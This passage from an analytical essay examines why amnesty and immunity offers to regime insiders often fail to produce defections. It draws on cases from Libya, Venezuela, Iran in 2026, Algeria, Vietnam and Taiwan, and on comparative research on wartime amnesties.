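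The offer also required an insider to do much more than leave. He had to attack, probably alone, a man surrounded by armed loyalists, and would certainly be killed if he failed. There is no sign that anybody tried. Fighters from Misrata caught and killed Gaddafi outside his home town of Sirte in October, and his defence minister, Abu Bakr Yunis Jabr, died in the same battle.

What had happened to Younis gave Gaddafi's men another reason to be wary. He had become the rebels' military commander after defecting. In late July, less than six months after he defected, the council recalled him from the front for questioning, and armed men from the rebel side killed him. Who ordered the killing remains disputed, but the rebels had failed to protect the most senior soldier to have changed sides.

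Later treatment of defectors was also harsh. In May 2013, with militiamen surrounding ministries in Tripoli, Libya's elected congress barred people who had held senior posts under Gaddafi from public office, with no exception for those who had joined the uprising. The law was so broad that the president of the congress, Mohamed Magariaf, resigned because he had once been one of Gaddafi's ambassadors, although he had broken with Gaddafi in 1980 and spent three decades in opposition. Nobody had promised defectors public office for life, but a Libyan official who wondered in 2011 whether the new rulers would treat him differently from the men who stayed would have been right to worry.

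### Venezuela in 2019

The Venezuelan opposition put its offer in the form of a law. In January 2019 President Nicolás Maduro began a second term after an election the opposition considered fraudulent. On 15 January the opposition-controlled National Assembly offered an amnesty to soldiers and civilian officials who helped restore constitutional order. The assembly had no real power, as SpaceWar's *Venezuela's parliament tries to lure military into disavowing Maduro* (2019) noted. The assembly's president, Juan Guaidó, said he was addressing the middle and lower ranks. Eight days later he declared himself interim president, and the United States and many other countries recognised him.

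"In Venezuela" (2019) translated a summary of the amnesty law that one deputy had circulated. The law would cancel civil, criminal, administrative and tax liability for investigations, sentences and sanctions going back to 1 January 1999, a month before Maduro's predecessor, Hugo Chávez, took office, so it covered both men's years in power. Guaidó asked his supporters to carry copies to soldiers and police officers. At one barracks, a commander accepted the document and said his men would read it, but added that he was loyal to Maduro. Other officers burned their copies, according to the Spanish-language site ALnavío. Officers who were privately interested would also have had good reason to burn theirs in front of colleagues.

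Caracas Chronicles' *Guaidó's Amnesty Offer* (2019) called the offer good politics but found the bill badly underdeveloped as a legal text. The bill would protect officers only once a transitional government existed, but Guaidó needed the army's support to form one.

Human rights lawyers disliked Venezuela's amnesty bill for a different reason. Human Rights Watch (2019) warned that its vague wording could give blanket impunity to officials responsible for serious abuses, which would conflict with the country's international obligations. If the drafters explicitly excluded torture, they would lose the officers who had ordered it, but if they left the wording vague, a later court could decide that the amnesty had never covered those officers.

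The most important insider to break with Maduro was General Manuel Ricardo Cristopher Figuera, the head of the intelligence service SEBIN. The US Treasury had sanctioned him on 15 February. He turned against Maduro at the end of April, when Guaidó called for a military uprising, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions on 7 May (Rubenfeld 2019, *U.S. Lifts Sanctions on Former Venezuelan Intelligence Official*). Vice President Mike Pence said he hoped this would embolden others, according to the Washington Free Beacon.

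Few others followed, and the uprising failed within a day. That week the Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela* (2019) counted 75 other Venezuelan officials the Trump administration had sanctioned, including the heads of the army, the national guard and the national police. In July the U.S. Treasury Department (2019) urged officials of the military counterintelligence agency, DGCIM, to take note of Figuera's example. Days earlier a navy captain, Rafael Acosta Arévalo, had died in DGCIM custody after the agency arrested him on suspicion of plotting against Maduro and, by all appearances, tortured him. The Treasury could unfreeze an official's bank account but could not reduce *P*, the penalty for being caught.

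The opposition dissolved Guaidó's interim government at the turn of 2023, while the regime it had meant to replace was still in power. An officer who had accepted its amnesty offer in 2019 then held a promise from a body that no longer existed.

In January 2026 American forces seized Maduro in Caracas, and his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. She too had been on the American sanctions list in 2019. Vladimir Padrino López, defence minister throughout 2019, was still in the post and recognised her as acting president. The commanders who had refused Guaidó's offer had therefore kept their positions for the seven years until Maduro fell.

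The soldiers who had rebelled did worse. In February 2026 the National Assembly, now controlled by Maduro's party, took up its own amnesty bill. The bill's first article offered a "general and full amnesty" for political and related crimes since 1999, according to JURIST's *Venezuela amnesty bill to come into effect within a week* (2026). The law that the assembly passed on 19 February was much narrower. It covered protests and violence linked to particular events and excluded anyone convicted of military rebellion, as EUAA reports. Soldiers convicted of rebellion for answering Guaidó's call in 2019 therefore could not benefit from it.

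### Amnesty for grave crimes

UN policy rules out amnesties for international crimes, but 22 per cent of the amnesties in Mallinder's dataset gave immunity for them. Of the 72 amnesties that covered state actors, 33 (46 per cent) gave this immunity, compared with 31 (21 per cent) of the 149 that covered only members of armed groups fighting the state. Governments usually write the amnesties, so they forgive their own side's worst crimes more readily than their opponents'.

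The timing is less helpful to an outsider. State actors benefited from only 15 per cent of the amnesties that governments granted during fighting with no talks under way. The figure was 39 per cent for amnesties in comprehensive peace agreements and 43 per cent for those that came later. Officers mostly receive legal protection when a war is over or nearly over, too late to persuade them to leave.

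Mallinder also reports that parties to peace agreements enacted 83 per cent of their amnesty commitments, 115 out of 138. This figure counts the laws adopted and does not show whether anyone later broke them. It also concerns bargains between two sides that both survived the war and could still hurt each other, whereas an individual defector has no such leverage over the people who promised to protect him. Mallinder cites a study by Geoff Dancy which concluded that amnesties hastily drafted by governments under heavy pressure are unlikely to be credible to the other side.

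Kim (2026), in *Crumbling Safe Havens?*, argues that international courts have helped amnesties for atrocities persist, although they were supposed to make them rarer. Rebels used to direct their wars from neighbouring countries in relative safety. The ICC, and national courts that try foreigners for atrocities committed abroad (universal jurisdiction), have made those refuges more dangerous, so going home under an amnesty looks better by comparison. Across many conflicts, Kim found that rebel groups that operated abroad and faced legal risk there were more likely to obtain amnesties, and that amnesties became more frequent as the risk of prosecution rose in the host countries. This correlation may not be causal, because groups that commit worse crimes may both attract prosecutors and need amnesties more. A working paper by Kim (2026) adds that where both the home and host states enforce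 the law, rebels have few safe exits and wars are more likely to continue.

An officer who has fled abroad from a ruler still in power cannot go home, unlike Kim's rebel commanders, who can return from exile under an amnesty from the government they were fighting. If his host country prosecutes him, he has nowhere better to go. Germany has convicted two Syrians who fled. Anwar Raslan, a colonel who had run interrogations at a prison in Damascus, defected in 2012 and received asylum. In 2022 a court in Koblenz sentenced him to life in prison for crimes against humanity. Eyad al-Gharib, who was far more junior, had helped take arrested demonstrators to the same prison before he deserted. He told German officials about this when he applied for asylum, and the court sentenced him to four and a half years, taking his desertion into account.

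An amnesty at home would not have protected them from a German court, and it did not protect Saif al-Islam Gaddafi from the ICC. The militia holding him released him in 2017 under an amnesty law that one of Libya's two rival parliaments had passed, but in 2020 the ICC's appeal judges ruled that the court could still try him.

Most engineers have far less to fear, but al-Gharib's case shows that courts can convict people well below the level of command. A technician whose system picked out demonstrators for arrest or chose missile targets might reasonably consult a lawyer before applying for asylum. Foreign governments can let him in and support his family during the war, and he can check that they have done so, but they cannot honestly promise that he will never be prosecuted.

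## How leaders hold on to their insiders, and the test in Iran in 2026

Foreign governments can shelter an engineer only after he has escaped, and his leader has usually spent years making sure that he stays. Much of that effort goes into coup-proofing, which means organizing the armed forces so that they cannot unite against the leader. Coup-proofing also makes amnesty offers less effective, because it makes it harder for officers to defect together.

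### How coup-proofing works

Many rulers keep rival forces that watch each other. Iran has had two armies since the 1979 revolution: the Artesh, or regular army, and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), whose first task is to protect the regime. Ynet's *Inside Iran’s Revolutionary Guards through the eyes of a defector* puts the Guard's strength at about 200,000 fighters, plus the Basij, a militia of 1 to 1.5 million people, many of them volunteers. The supreme leader, the cleric who heads the state, appoints the Guard's commander. An Artesh general who thinks of changing sides has to expect the Guard to stay loyal, and he can't ask its officers what they think without giving himself away.

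Iran's rulers also barred both armies from politics for decades. Izadi (2026), in *The War with Iran Made the IRGC Stronger*, notes that the constitution made it a crime for soldiers to take part in factional disputes or election campaigns. The first two supreme leaders, Ruhollah Khomeini and Ali Khamenei, publicly warned the armed forces about this at least thirteen times between 1979 and 2014. The Guard still gained a great deal of economic and political influence.

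Leaders often promote officers for loyalty. An officer who would never have become a general under another leader can expect little from the next government, so even a promise of complete safety would leave him much worse off than he is now.

Shared guilt binds insiders to a regime they might otherwise have left. In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of anti-government protesters. Holly Dagres, in The Washington Institute's *For Iranians to Rise Up, a Clear Path for Regime Defectors*, puts the number in the tens of thousands. A man who fired on those crowds cannot receive a lawful amnesty for it, and he must also fear the relatives of the dead. Each time the regime orders another unit to shoot, fewer of its men could safely accept an amnesty offer.

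Two senior men who left Iran's security services described the other methods to the German broadcaster DW. Omid, whose real name DW withheld, had commanded special forces, and Reza had worked for the intelligence ministry. Fakti's *The Ayatollahs People*, a reprint of the DW investigation, lists the privileges that came with Omid's rank, including lucrative contracts for officers' companies. An officer can't take such a contract abroad, and it would lose its value if the regime fell.

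The privileges came with close supervision. Omid said that the authorities took officers' passports, decided which schools their children attended and stopped them from going freely to weddings. They also vetted the women officers wanted to marry. Omid could not tell his wife what his job was, which must have made it hard to discuss leaving it.

Senior officers could live in special housing complexes with their own mosques, schools and hospitals, where residents could not put up satellite dishes. Saeid Golkar, a political scientist at the University of Tennessee, told DW that this isolation makes peer pressure and indoctrination more effective and officers less likely to resist using force against civilians. The isolation also separates officers from the kind of outside friends and relatives who persuaded many Syrian soldiers to leave.

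Fear for their families kept some Syrian officers from defecting, and Iran's rulers appear to exploit the same fear. In Alhurra's *Defectors Describe Cracks Inside Iran's Revolutionary Guard*, an Iranian opposition politician says the Guard's intelligence service arrested many deserters' relatives. His movement is fighting the regime, so his claim should be treated with caution, but DW also withheld details about Omid and Reza partly to protect their families.

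### Loyalty and competence

Coup-proofing can mean passing over the best officers, because they are often not the most loyal. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) explains why a dictator may have to choose between loyalty and competence. A vizier is a ruler's closest deputy, and plotters will sometimes ask him to join them. A competent vizier is better at judging which plotters are strong enough to win.

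Suppose that one plot in five would succeed, and that a vizier gains 100 by joining a successful plot and loses 100 by joining a failed one. A vizier who can't tell which plots will succeed expects 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 100 = −60 from joining, so he stays loyal. A vizier who can tell joins only the plot that will bring the ruler down. These numbers are invented, and the published model is more elaborate. Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators, especially weak and vulnerable ones, choose mediocre but loyal subordinates over competent ones.

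An amnesty offer puts an insider in much the same position as the vizier. An insider who can judge the leader's chances accurately will accept when the leader is about to fall, while one who can't will probably stay until leaving no longer matters.

Paine (2022) points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can also be disloyal without staging a coup, by standing aside when someone else tries to take power. A competent army can survive a change of regime, since the new rulers will need soldiers too, so it has less reason to defend the old ruler. Suppose a professional army would defeat an uprising 80 per cent of the time if it fought, and a loyalist militia 50 per cent of the time. If the army fights only half the time and the militia always fights, the ruler survives 40 per cent of uprisings with the army and 50 per cent with the militia.

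Egypt's army behaved roughly as Paine would expect. It survived the fall of President Hosni Mubarak in 2011, briefly governed the country, and removed his elected successor in 2013.

Paine's argument gives outsiders a reason to promise the professional army a place in the next state, and suggests that threatening to dissolve the army will make it fight harder. Iranian officers had seen the Americans dissolve the army next door in Iraq in 2003, after its soldiers had gone home as asked.

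### "Complete immunity" or "certain death"

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed Ali Khamenei and several of his top commanders that day. In a speech a few hours later, President Trump told the Guard, the armed forces and the police to lay down their weapons. He promised them "complete immunity" if they did and "certain death" if they did not. He also told ordinary Iranians to take over their government once the bombing ended.

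Trump repeated the offer of immunity on 5 March at a White House event for the Major League Soccer champions. He also asked the armed forces to stand up for the Iranian people and help take back their country, according to *US President Trump urges Iran's IRGC to surrender, offers 'full immunity'* (Goreja, 2026). At the same event, he urged Iranian diplomats around the world to request asylum (Iran International, *Trump urges Iran diplomats around the world to seek asylum*, 2026).

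Trump asked Iranian soldiers both to lay down their weapons and to help take back the country. A soldier could lay down his weapon by going home, but to help take back the country he would have to join an uprising that had not started. Trump also did not explain how anyone could accept the offer. The Americans were attacking from the air and sea, so an Iranian soldier had nobody to surrender to, and a pilot could not see which men in a barracks had put down their rifles.

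Axios' *3 pledges Trump has made on Iran* cites two specialists who thought the promise needed more backing. Srinjoy Bose of the University of New South Wales said there was no guarantee that Trump or the international community would protect Iranians who took up arms against the regime. Daniel Schneiderman, a former American defence official, called the offer an important signal but wondered how much substance it had. The day after repeating the offer, Trump demanded Iran's unconditional surrender.

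### Reza Pahlavi's list

Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last Shah, had already begun collecting the names of potential defectors. After the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, he advertised a QR code that insiders could use to sign up on the website of Iran International, a Persian-language news channel based in London. In January 2026 he said that more than 100,000 people from the security forces and government ministries had signed up.

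We can't conclude much from this number, because signing up takes little effort and a prankster or an intelligence ministry agent can scan a QR code as easily as a colonel can. Dagres knew of no official, American or otherwise, who had offered to vet the names.

Vetting is slow. When Omid contacted DW in early 2026, its journalists wondered whether the regime had sent him to discredit them with false information. They corresponded with him for several months and checked his documents, photographs and videos, according to La Opinión's *Irán* (2026), a Spanish version of the investigation. Vetting 100,000 people in a similar way would probably require a government.

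Even the sincere people on the list had no reason to act yet. Signing up gave them no way out of the country, and they could not see whether their colleagues had signed too. During the war Pahlavi told his supporters to stay at home and wait for his final call.

### What officials claimed and what Dagres counted

American officials said the pressure was working. In March the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "we're starting to see defections" and that the government was freezing Iranian leaders' bank accounts to see who came forward. Trump spoke of many military defections. On 31 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, claimed that the strikes were causing widespread desertions and shortages of key personnel.

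Dagres found reports of only five high-level defections:

| Who defected | When | Already abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Chargé d'affaires at the embassy in Austria | January, before the offer | Yes |
| Senior official at the UN mission in Geneva | January, before the offer | Yes |
| Two other diplomats | During the war | Probably |
| Interior Ministry official | During the war | Unclear |

The first two left after the killing of protesters, so at most three of the five can have been responding to Trump. A list on Kris Yotam's wiki includes two Iranian diplomats who applied for asylum in 2026, one in Copenhagen and the other the chargé d'affaires in Canberra. They may be the two wartime diplomats in the table. *Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands* (Asadzade, 2026) found no credible reports in March of significant defections from the Guard or the military leadership.

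The officials and Dagres may have been talking about different people. She thinks the officials meant lower-ranking men who were shirking or deserting, and she accepts that there were some. These men had not affected the course of the war.

### Why so few senior insiders left

Dagres blames the offer itself, because neither the United States nor Israel had publicly offered defectors money, a specific country to go to or a guarantee against trial. The CIA invited Iranians to contact it through social media while the regime had shut down the internet, and Washington made little use of the satellite channels that many Iranians watch. Insiders had sometimes left when someone arranged it, as when a CIA programme persuaded several Iranian nuclear scientists to defect in the early 2000s.

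Better arrangements would surely have helped some officers whose superiors held their passports, but the lack of them cannot fully explain why so few insiders left. Most of Iran's diplomats were already abroad, and Trump had publicly invited them to seek asylum. Dagres counted only four who left, two of them before Trump's invitation, though Iran has embassies in many countries. Money may not have made much difference either, since few Syrian deserters seem to have left for it.

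A legal text would also have done little by itself. Juan Guaidó had an amnesty bill in Venezuela and hardly any officers accepted it, while the Taliban got whole garrisons to leave their posts with oral guarantees. The Taliban had men on the spot who could carry out both the promise and the threat, whereas Trump could carry out only the threat. Michael Pregent, who worked with tribal leaders and defectors during the American campaign in Iraq, told Iran International that the Americans had built trust there by giving defectors equipment, radio support and armed backing.

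Dagres also argues that American and Israeli words and actions turned the war into a fight for survival for many of the regime's members. The strikes killed around 50 senior officials, and an official who feared he was on the target list could not know whether laying down his weapon would take him off it. Asadzade adds that the strikes hit schools and hospitals, and that Trump suggested Iran's map might look different after the war. An officer who left in those weeks could feel that he was abandoning his country as well as his government.

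Izadi's survey of 2,667 Iranian adults gives evidence of how they react to an outside threat. It was under way when Iran fired missiles at Israel on 13 April 2024, in retaliation for a strike on its consulate in Damascus. The share who strongly opposed a political role for the Guard's leaders was 35 percentage points lower after that date, and the same share for the Artesh was about 8.5 points lower. Some respondents may have been afraid to criticise the Guard during a crisis, and the survey covered the public, not serving officers. Bombing also doesn't always strengthen loyalty. Iraqi soldiers deserted in huge numbers under it in 2003, although they also faced an invading army and expected Saddam to lose.

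Ideology is harder to test, because a committed officer and one who is merely trapped both stay at their posts. Dagres thinks commitment and deep loyalty largely explain why no members of the top political elite defected. Such beliefs can be slow to change, so a speech from Washington is unlikely to change them in a week. Reza, who used to cry during prayers and was ready to die as a martyr, turned against the regime only gradually, as he watched it repress protests. He regrets serving it for 10 or 11 years.

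The regime's structure also helped it survive the loss of its leader. Asadzade contrasts Iran with Saddam's Iraq and Gaddafi's Libya, which depended much more on one man. Iran spreads power across the Guard, the Basij, the clergy, the courts and a large network of religious organisations. Dagres writes that after the June 2025 war the security services had four layers of active and retired senior officers ready to fill vacancies. One general's departure would therefore have done less damage than in Libya, and his colleagues would have had less reason to see it as a sign of collapse.

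If Paine is right, the Artesh should have been readier than the Guard to stand aside, and some analysts expected it to side with the people. It had not done so when Dagres wrote. This counts somewhat against Paine's argument, but the war was a poor test because there was no uprising for the Artesh to join and no new government to offer it a place. Trump also made the same offer to the Artesh, the Guard and the police, although the Artesh had the most to gain from a separate one.

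Insiders probably stayed mainly because they expected the regime to last. Dagres notes that many intelligence assessments predicted it would survive the war. An officer who believed this had good reason to refuse even a trustworthy offer, and nothing the Americans did later would have changed his mind. Trump said in June that he had never cared about regime change in Iran, and on 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war. An officer who had deserted in March would have seen the United States make a deal with the government he had fled.

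Iranian officials had another reason to stay, because the Americans had left Venezuela's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, in charge after seizing Maduro. On 5 March Trump told Axios that he had to be involved in choosing Iran's next leader "like with Delcy". A senior Iranian official could reasonably conclude that the Americans preferred to deal with whoever was still in office.

All these explanations applied at once, so we cannot tell from this case how much each mattered. The diplomats' behaviour suggests that a safe exit was not enough, and the Artesh's suggests that the prospect of a future after the regime was not enough either, at least when nobody had promised one.

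### The men who did leave

Murad (a pseudonym) was a major in the Guard at a base on the outskirts of Tehran. After the ceasefire in April he told his superiors that his son was ill, left and never came back. He later escaped overland with his family to Azerbaijan, where his father's relatives took them in. He told Alhurra that senior commanders hid with their families while leaving lower ranks in bases they knew the enemy would bomb. Shortly before he escaped, the Guard's intelligence service arrested 20 of his colleagues for supposedly contacting Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. He said they had asked for better meals and some consideration for what the men were going through.

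His reasons are similar to those of the Syrian deserters. He feared death and arrest, and he had relatives across the border. He does not mention Trump's offer in Alhurra's account.

Opposition leaders told Alhurra that thousands of officers and soldiers had left the Guard and the Basij since the start of the year. Some had refused to fire on protesters, others feared air strikes, and others had lost pay and benefits. These leaders want the regime to fall, and the US government founded Alhurra to reach Arab audiences. A Guard colonel who had fled to Turkey agreed to an interview but then withdrew, afraid that the Guard's foreign operations branch would find him. His fear is reasonable, since American prosecutors have charged an Iranian and two Canadians over a plot in 2020 and 2021 to kill an Iranian defector and his spouse in Maryland.

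There are other reports of men leaving their posts. Dagres mentions officers who left their barracks, men who deserted missile and Basij units in Tehran, and children on duty at checkpoints, which suggests a shortage of adults. The Yeshiva World's *IRAN IN CRISIS* relays a claim from Israel's Channel 14 that Guard members were leaving because they could no longer live on their salaries, but the channel relied on one unnamed source. The internet shutdown made all of this hard to check.

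Even if the opposition is right, few fighters deserted for such a large force. Five thousand deserters would be 2.5 per cent of the Guard's 200,000 fighters, not counting the Basij. Syria's army lost at least 20,000 of its 295,000 men to desertion, or about 7 per cent, and survived for another decade.

The denial argument depends on whether the specialists left, and most of them evidently kept working. In April Izadi judged the Guard still effective in combat. Its suppliers of weapons parts also kept working. The Times of Israel's *How Iran’s hidden web of military agencies is slipping hardware* (2026) presents a Reuters investigation into more than 5,000 secret procurement agencies, which had imported at least $2 billion in military goods since January 2025. One of them bought rocket propellant and missile and drone parts throughout the first four months of the war.

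### Purges and executions up to November 2026

The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. In August the new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, replaced much of the security leadership. He had still not appeared in public since taking over, according to Al-Monitor's *'More confrontational': Iran's new hardline security leadership* (2026). *Iran’s new military command and strategic shift toward offensive deterrence* (2026), from the state broadcaster PressTV, presented the appointments as a move towards ideological cohesion and unified command.

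Opposition activists told Alhurra in October that the purge had then reached the Artesh, the regular forces, where the regime had replaced dozens of officers with former Guard men. *Opposition Activists* (Hussein, 2026), the Arabic article that reports this, adds that Mojtaba had appointed the commander of the joint wartime headquarters as chief of the general staff and told him to finish merging the two bodies.

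If the activists are right, Mojtaba chose officers for their loyalty, much as Egorov and Sonin would expect of a vulnerable ruler. He also gave up some of the older protection against coups, because the Artesh is less of a counterweight to the Guard if former Guard officers run it. Golkar (2026) argues in *Why the IRGC Is the War's Biggest Winner* that the Guard has almost become the state itself, and that Iran's future depends on whether the Guard stays cohesive.

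The regime also executed people it accused of helping its enemies. In August it executed two men for passing military and security intelligence to Mossad, according to PressTV's *Two Mossad operatives convicted of supplying security information to Israel executed* (2026). In September it executed Hossein Pedaran for giving Israel information about military sites, PressTV's *Man convicted of spying for Israel, providing information on missile sites executed* (2026) reported.

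On 8 November the judiciary announced the execution of three men over armed attacks during the January protests, and accused them of acting for the United States and Israel. The group Iran Human Rights counted at least 36 executions over those protests and at least 691 in total between January and October (Khaama Press, *Iran Executes Three Men Over January Protest Attacks*, 2026). Two weeks later, Rad reported that courts had sentenced at least 121 people to death over the protests (*Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount*, 2026).

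These reports do not identify the condemned as insiders, but an insider would notice them. On 1 September Trump had again called on Iranians to rise up and fight. By then a court could easily treat any contact with Americans as espionage.

The regime did have disloyal insiders. In mid-November a Guard commander admitted that foreign intelligence had deeply infiltrated both the Guard and the intelligence ministry, according to *IRGC Commander Admits Deep Infiltration Across Iran's Regime* (Hamidi, 2026), published on a website that opposes the regime. Informants are more useful to Israel in their jobs than in exile, so Israel had little reason to help its best-placed contacts leave. Israel's success in recruiting informants also made the Guard more suspicious of everyone else, including men like Murad's colleagues, who had complained about the food.

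## What amnesties offered during wars achieve on average

One war, such as Iran's, is not enough to judge how well amnesty offers usually work, so political scientists have compared amnesties across many wars. Governments offered nearly all of these amnesties to get rebels to stop fighting, whereas in Iran outsiders made the offer to the government's own men. There seems to be no similar collection of offers to insiders, so any estimate of their average effect has to start from the results for rebels.

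### Amnesties during and after the fighting

Dancy (2018), in *Deals with the Devil*, tested whether amnesties help to end internal wars, using data on every amnesty that governments enacted in such wars since 1946. In *The Impact of Amnesties on Violence and Peace*, a summary for a German peace-building network, he counts 297 laws aimed at ending civil wars. Only 77 (26 per cent) explicitly protected people who had committed serious human rights violations. Governments passed 60 per cent of the amnesties during the fighting, often to persuade rebel soldiers to defect.

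Wartime amnesties did not make a war more likely to end, and the wars in which governments passed them tended to last longer. Amnesties passed after a war made renewed fighting less likely, unless they forgave atrocities. Amnesties were also more effective as part of a peace agreement.

Dancy thinks rebels take a wartime offer for a trick or a sign that the government is weak. Both reactions fit the earlier inequality, because a rebel who suspects a trick has little trust in the promise (*c*), and a rebel who sees weakness becomes more confident that his own side will survive (*q*). Dancy explains the result about atrocities by arguing that when a government forgives massacres, future rebels learn that extreme violence is likely to go unpunished.

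He also studied amnesties meant to make a transition to democracy easier for authoritarian rulers, and found no evidence that they reduced repression afterwards. These amnesties are more relevant to regime insiders, but he measured what happened after the transition, not whether the rulers would have given up power without them.

Individual cases vary a great deal around these averages. Dancy writes that an amnesty may have worked in Mozambique in 1992 but did not work in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2009.

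### When governments make the offer

Wartime amnesties could be associated with longer wars without prolonging them, because governments choose when to offer an amnesty. Suppose amnesties have no effect. To use invented numbers, the government is winning in 50 wars, and 60 per cent of these end within two years. In another 50 neither side can win, and 20 per cent end within two years. The table shows what a researcher would see if governments offered an amnesty in half of the 100 wars.

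| Who makes the offers | Wars with an amnesty that end within two years | Wars without one that end within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly winning governments (40 winning, 10 stuck) | 26 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
| Mostly stuck governments (10 winning, 40 stuck) | 14 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

Because of the selection problem, an amnesty that has no effect appears to nearly double the chance of peace if most offers come from governments that are winning, and to nearly halve it if most come from governments in a stalemate.

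A related difficulty is that longer wars give governments more chances to pass an amnesty. Even if governments announced amnesties at random, a war that lasted twenty years would be more likely to have one than a war that lasted six months.

Dancy used statistical models that account for selection. Such models can help a great deal, but they depend on researchers having measured whatever led governments to offer amnesty. How close a rebel army is to collapse, for example, is hard to measure, and the government may know it when the researcher does not.

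The direction of this bias depends partly on when governments offer amnesty. In *Stick then carrot* (2021), Daniels used data on conflicts from 1990 to 2011 and found that governments were more likely to offer amnesty during a civil war after many rebels had died. She argues that rebels are less likely to mistake an offer from a winning government for weakness, that the government gives up little by making it, and that it may encourage foot soldiers to defect or give rebel leaders a reason to stop. Her doctoral thesis, *Buying peace* (2016), adds that governments use amnesties to pick off weaker groups, which are easier to settle with.

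If she is right, selection should make wartime amnesties look more effective than they are, which makes Dancy's finding that they don't shorten wars harder to dismiss. But heavy rebel losses don't always mean that a government is winning, since both sides may be losing many men in a war that nobody can end.

Loyle, Binningsbø and Gates (2026), in *Amnesty as a weapon of war*, also treat amnesty as a non-violent tactic that governments use alongside military ones to influence how a war goes. They study how governments use it to give rebels an incentive to defect. The subtitle of a 2017 conference paper of theirs refers to "government strength", so they too have been interested in which side is ahead when a government offers amnesty.

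### What a wartime amnesty changes

Daniels (2020), in *How and When Amnesty during Conflict Affects Conflict Termination*, counted 269 amnesties during conflicts between 1975 and 2011. A separate dataset lists 68 amnesties after conflicts in the same years. On these counts, about 80 per cent of amnesties came during the fighting, more than Dancy's 60 per cent, presumably because the researchers defined their cases differently.

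Daniels treated each pairing of a government and a rebel group as its own conflict, and distinguished four outcomes: a negotiated settlement, a rebel victory, a government victory and a reduction in the fighting. She then tested three ways in which an amnesty could matter:

- It could give rebels a direct incentive to stop.
- It could reduce the commitment problem, which is the difficulty each side has in believing that the other will keep its side of a deal.
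- It could help the government militarily, for instance by thinning out the rebels.

The strongest effect was on the commitment problem, though she had expected the incentive to matter most. A rebel group that hands in its weapons can no longer punish a government that breaks its word. An amnesty makes the rest of the deal easier to believe because the government gives up an easy way to take revenge on the disarmed rebels, which is to prosecute them. This fits Dancy's result that amnesties do better inside peace agreements.

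Daniels also found that amnesties could lead to negotiated settlements or give the government a military advantage. Her findings look more encouraging than Dancy's, but she could count a war that shrank without ending as an effect, while Dancy looked at whether the war ended. Daniels's thesis, which covered the same years, had found that amnesties also worked as a direct incentive, so her result on direct incentives may depend on how she set up the test.

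Several of these effects occurred in Algeria's civil war. The army had pressed the government to cancel the 1991 election results, and the war that followed killed between 44,000 and 150,000 people. In 1999 the government passed an amnesty as part of its talks with the more moderate rebel army, the AIS, and about 1,500 fighters reportedly accepted it. When it expired after six months, President Abdelaziz Bouteflika issued a more generous amnesty that covered even the most serious crimes. The leaders of the AIS and of a faction that had split from the hard-line GIA decided to stop fighting, and between 2,000 and 4,000 more fighters turned themselves in. The army slowly defeated the rest of the GIA, which had effectively disappeared by 2002.

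Bouteflika gave the fighters who waited better terms than those who came in on time, which is the opposite of what the earlier calculation about deadlines supports. More of them came in anyway. Perhaps the people who mattered most had committed crimes that the 1999 law did not forgive, or perhaps they were following their leaders, who could negotiate for the whole group. But any Algerian rebel who saw this would have had good reason to ignore the next deadline.

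Nigeria made a similar offer in 2009 to militants in the oil-producing Niger Delta, and combined it with monthly payments and training. Attacks by rebels and militias then became less likely in districts with oil fields, relative to districts in the region without them. This comparison helps with selection, because anything that affected both kinds of district equally cannot explain the difference, but it does not separate the effect of the legal protection from that of the money.

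### Radio messages to the Lord's Resistance Army

The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) is a rebel group that began in northern Uganda, moved into neighbouring countries and abducted many of its fighters as children. Radio stations in the region broadcast messages urging the fighters to come home. *The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2018) measures the effects of these broadcasts.

Hills block FM radio, so two places at the same distance from a transmitter can have very different reception for reasons unrelated to who is winning the war. The researchers divided the region into grid cells and followed each over time, so they could compare places that received more defection messages with places that received fewer because of the terrain.

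The messages reduced deaths, violence against civilians and clashes with security forces. The version of the study published in 2020 also reports more defections. This is better evidence that a message can work by itself than anything from Iraq, where the coalition dropped leaflets on the same troops it bombed.

Defection messages of this kind explain how to surrender, what immunity fighters can expect and how the courts will treat them, and say that their families and communities are willing to take them back. Uganda had offered rebels an amnesty since 2000, so the broadcasts mostly told LRA fighters about an existing offer. Many of these fighters had not chosen to join, and lived in remote areas with few other sources of news. The information probably made more difference to them than it would to a Syrian conscript who had a phone and a relative on the other side.

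A fighter who believes an amnesty offer still needs someone to receive him. A joint US and UK government review of how people defect from armed groups treats this as a separate step, "Crossing the line", which covers reception and processing. Trump's offer to Iranian soldiers included no such arrangements.

### Counting defectors in Vietnam

South Vietnam's government started the Chieu Hoi ("Open Arms") programme in 1963, with American support, to persuade communist fighters to change sides. It promised them safety, food and job training, and publicised the offer through leaflets, loudspeakers and the testimony of earlier defectors. By the early 1970s officials had counted more than 190,000 defectors, including about 47,000 in 1969.

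Many people doubted these totals. A farmer who wanted food or identity papers could claim to be a guerrilla, and officials had a reason to accept his claim because their superiors judged them by the number of defectors. For a time the authorities also paid people for bringing in defectors, which made it profitable to invent some. Most defectors were low-ranking local fighters or helpers, and few came from the North Vietnamese regular army. Some may have come in only to rest and then gone back.

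The best year also followed the communists' heavy losses in the Tet Offensive of 1968, when they attacked cities across the South. This fits the order Daniels describes, in which the offer comes after the losses, and Hosmer's finding that soldiers gave up in large numbers after sustained attack and hunger, however skilful the propaganda. The annual totals don't show how many of the 47,000 would have left without the programme.

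Even the genuine defectors did not decide the Vietnam War, which the communists won in 1975. The communists could replace local guerrillas with new recruits and North Vietnamese troops.

### Mercy and execution in Taiwan

Chiang Kai-shek's government retreated to Taiwan in 1949 after losing the civil war in mainland China. It knew little about the island, where underground communists had set up more than 250 branches with over 2,000 members. Its secret police tortured suspects, and newspapers publicised executions. But under martial law, the government also offered mercy to communists who defected and gave information.

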